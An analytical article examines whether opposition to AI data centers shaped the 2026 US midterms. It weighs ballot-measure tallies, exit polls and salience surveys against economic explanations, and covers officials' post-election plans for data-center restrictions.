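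CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures in 10 states and also found Harwood was the only one where the side favoring restrictions lost. Lundry's total includes four separate votes in one Ohio city and nine measures that never mentioned data centers, which may be why it is higher. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the election, counted two industry wins among 41 measures.

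The vote shares below come from Lundry.

| Place | What voters decided | Share for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | Whether to restrict data centers | 88% |
| Perry, Ohio | Requiring a bond from very large data centers that seek a tax break | 87% |
| Alhambra, California | Locking in the city's ban | 83%, count incomplete |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Overturning four rezonings for data centers | About 80% |
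| Ashville, Ohio | Canceling the village's deal for two data centers and a gas plant | About 80% |
| Grove City, Ohio | Requiring a public vote on big developments | 55% |
| Sprigg Township, Ohio | Adopting zoning | 53% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Requiring a review and hearing for large industrial projects | About 25% |

In Wilmington, the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer, and residents still voted about four to one against the rezonings.

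Across all 47 measures, the side favoring restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. That is almost the same as the October poll's 72%, but it doesn't confirm the poll, because these votes were only about 0.2% of the more than 116 million cast for the House and came from places that aren't typical of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 47 measures. Measures like these usually reach the ballot after residents gather signatures because a developer has proposed something nearby or they fear one will, and towns that welcome data centers have little reason to vote on banning them.

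For example, suppose opposition is 80% in half the country's towns and 50% in the other half. If only the first half hold votes, the ballot results will show 80% opposition, although the average across all towns is 65%.

The wording and type of measure also seem to have mattered. Lundry found that the side favoring restrictions averaged 81% in ten advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers, 71% in votes on bans above a certain size or power use, and only 51% in votes on general rules for development. Different towns voted on each type, so the averages don't isolate the effect of wording. About three-quarters of the 430 people who voted in Harwood rejected its measure, which was one of the general rules. Some of them may have been objecting to more procedure for every industrial project, not supporting data centers.

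### What voters said in the exit polls

The exit polls give a broader test because they covered voters in every state. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed a data center in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground state. Lundry gives CBS's national figures by party, shown here beside the October poll's.

| Group | October poll, adults | CBS News exit poll, voters |
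|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72% | 76% |
| Democrats | 81% | 87% |
| Independents | 76% | 78% |
| Republicans | 58% | 62% |

The party makeup of the electorate doesn't explain the 4-point difference. Weighting the exit poll's party figures by the shares of adults that Ipsos uses gives about the same total:

0.28 × 87% + 0.42 × 78% + 0.30 × 62% ≈ 76%

Voters may care more about local development than nonvoters do, or opposition may have grown during the last weeks of advertising, but the two surveys largely agree.

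Lundry also cites NBC News, which found 76% opposed, and the AP Voter Poll, which found about three-quarters. All three figures come from one survey, the Voter Poll, which the research company SSRS ran for the television networks and the Associated Press (SSRS, 2026). The poll covered more than 100,000 voters, most of them interviewed between October 22 and November 3, and combined random samples with opt-in ones, according to Boak (2026) in *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt*. The margin of error for the full sample is 0.6 points, but this doesn't cover any bias from the opt-in part.

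Boak also reports that about 6 in 10 voters said AI would do more to hurt society. That is close to the October poll's 57%, though the voters answered a different question, one about the future.

### How much the issue mattered to voters

An issue can have a large majority on one side and still change few votes. An issue's salience is how much it matters to people when they choose a candidate. Nearly everyone opposes potholes, for example, but few people choose a senator because of them. The October poll's published AI results show which side people take on AI but not how much the issue affected their vote.

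Other surveys tried to measure how much AI mattered to voters, with very different results. TrueDot questioned 1,952 registered voters in late October for a survey that OpenAI paid for. Lundry reports TrueDot's results and NBC's exit poll figures, and Reason reports NBC's October poll.

| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
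| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all, then how much | 33% influenced |
| TrueDot, all voters | The most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |

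TrueDot split its sample at random, and the margin of error on the 24-point gap is only about 4 points, so chance differences between the two halves can't explain it. People asked how much something influenced them tend to assume it should have influenced them a little. A yes-or-no question makes it easier to say it had no influence, though some people may say "no" to avoid a follow-up question. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the same survey produced the 57%.

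*Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) repeats a report that 56% of voters called AI a "major" factor, but that figure combines the 33% who called it major with the 23% who called it crucial. Most voters also gave one of those two answers about other issues. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption crucial or major, 89% said so of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. With the 56% for AI and data centers, those shares add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major.

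Counting only the "crucial" answers separates the issues more clearly. In the AP Voter Poll, a slim majority called corruption crucial, about half said the same of high prices, and about a quarter said so of AI. When voters had to name a top issue, the economy and the state of democracy led the list, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December. AI was still far behind jobs and the cost of living.

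### Newsweek's count of defeated "boosters"

The day after the election, Newsweek reported that the Republicans who lost had mostly been AI "boosters" on its scorecard. It counted 13 boosters among 15 defeated House Republicans, or 87%, and named all 13. It also said that two of five defeated Republican senators had booster scores, "or 60 percent", but two of five is 40%. It reached 60% only by counting Darline Graham as a third booster because of her campaign donations, not her score.

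The House count was also made before all the races were settled. Democrats eventually gained 44 seats, some open and others defended by incumbents. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, for example, lost a race that wasn't settled until November 22.

A bigger problem is that Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, so readers can't tell whether 87% among the losers is unusually high. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 on data centers, which suggests that many of the winners were boosters too. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters and AI had no influence on who lost, 15 losers would include at least 13 boosters about 40% of the time. If 70% were boosters, it would happen about 13% of the time, and if half were, less than 1%.

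The national swing is another explanation. Republicans won the national House vote by about 2.6 points in 2024 and lost it by about 13.5 in 2026, a swing of about 16 points. If every district had moved by that much, any Republican who won by less than 16 points in 2024 would have lost, whatever their views on AI. All 13 boosters Newsweek names won by less than that in 2024, nine of them by less than 6 points, though some had redrawn districts in 2026.

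A better test would compare boosters and skeptics who won by similar margins in 2024. Suppose 20 Republican boosters and 20 Republican skeptics had each won by 10 to 20 points that year, and 14 of the boosters lost in November but only 8 of the skeptics did. That would be some evidence that voters punished boosters. But the two groups might also differ in other ways, such as how closely they had tied themselves to Trump.

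### AI against prices and Trump

Some commentators think data centers helped decide the election. The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) makes this argument in its headline. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. CBS News (2026) found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. It reported on election night that opponents in Ohio voted for Sherrod Brown, who won the state's Senate race.

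This pattern would appear even if data centers hadn't changed a single vote, because Democrats were both more opposed to data centers and more numerous among voters. Suppose 87% of people who voted Democratic and 62% of people who voted Republican opposed a local data center, the rates the exit poll found for Democrats and Republicans. Of every 100 voters, about 49 would be opponents who voted Democratic (56 × 87%) and 26 would be opponents who voted Republican (42 × 62%), so Democrats would win about 65% of opponents.

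NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports on a separate exit poll that Hart Research conducted for the advocacy group Climate Power. In that poll, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas. But voters who prefer one party's position on an issue can still choose a candidate for other reasons.

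Reason cites contrary evidence from an analysis of campaign ads, in which Democrats who put data centers at the front of their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Democrats may also have used the issue most in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway.

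The evidence that prices and Trump influenced the vote is stronger than the evidence for AI. In the AP Voter Poll, about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about 8 in 10 of those voters chose the Democratic House candidate. They made up about 53% of all voters (two-thirds × 80%), which is nearly all of the 56% who voted Democratic. These answers partly reflect party loyalty too. But voters also ranked prices and corruption well above AI, and Democrats gained across the country, including in places with no planned data center.

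Data centers alone couldn't plausibly have produced a lead that large. Even if all of the 3% who named data centers as their most important issue had switched from Republican to Democrat because of it, that would account for only about 6 points of the 13.5-point Democratic lead. The group's real effect must have been smaller, because many of them would have voted Democratic anyway, though some people who put another issue first may also have switched because of data centers.

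In a close race, though, a small shift can decide the result. Brown won Ohio by about 5 points, so 2.5% of voters switching to him over data centers would account for the whole margin, but there is no good evidence of how many did.

The two explanations also overlap. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers, at 23%. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it voters could see and vote against. Someone who voted Democratic because of a rising power bill and blamed a data center for it fits both explanations.

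### What officials have done since the vote

Most of the winners don't take office until January, so by early December they had announced more than they had done. The new Democratic governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all ran on hard-line positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa's promised pause in Texas would be the most immediate action.

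Wall Street analysts expect the Democratic victories to slow data center construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026). Mathis quotes Politico as saying that the results are unlikely to stop data centers but could make them more expensive to build. Companies could also move projects to states with fewer restrictions, and new governors may not want to lose the investment.

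The clearest change in Congress came on November 11, when Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to endorse a nationwide moratorium on data centers. The tech industry expects Democrats to question its executives in hearings and to fight Republican efforts to block state AI laws. House Democrats plan to focus their first 100 days on the cost of living and on investigating Trump, with early votes on healthcare.

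Democrats can't regulate AI on their own even after January. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, 4 more than Democrats will have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators.

The local restrictions fit the October poll's 72% well, at least in the places that voted for them. The governors' plans are harder to compare with the poll because it didn't ask about bans or conditions. Hawley's moratorium goes further than anything the poll asked the 66% who opposed new data centers to support. About two-thirds of adults wanted more federal regulation of AI itself. The election has so far brought the promise of hearings and a Congress more willing to act, but not the votes to overcome Trump's opposition.
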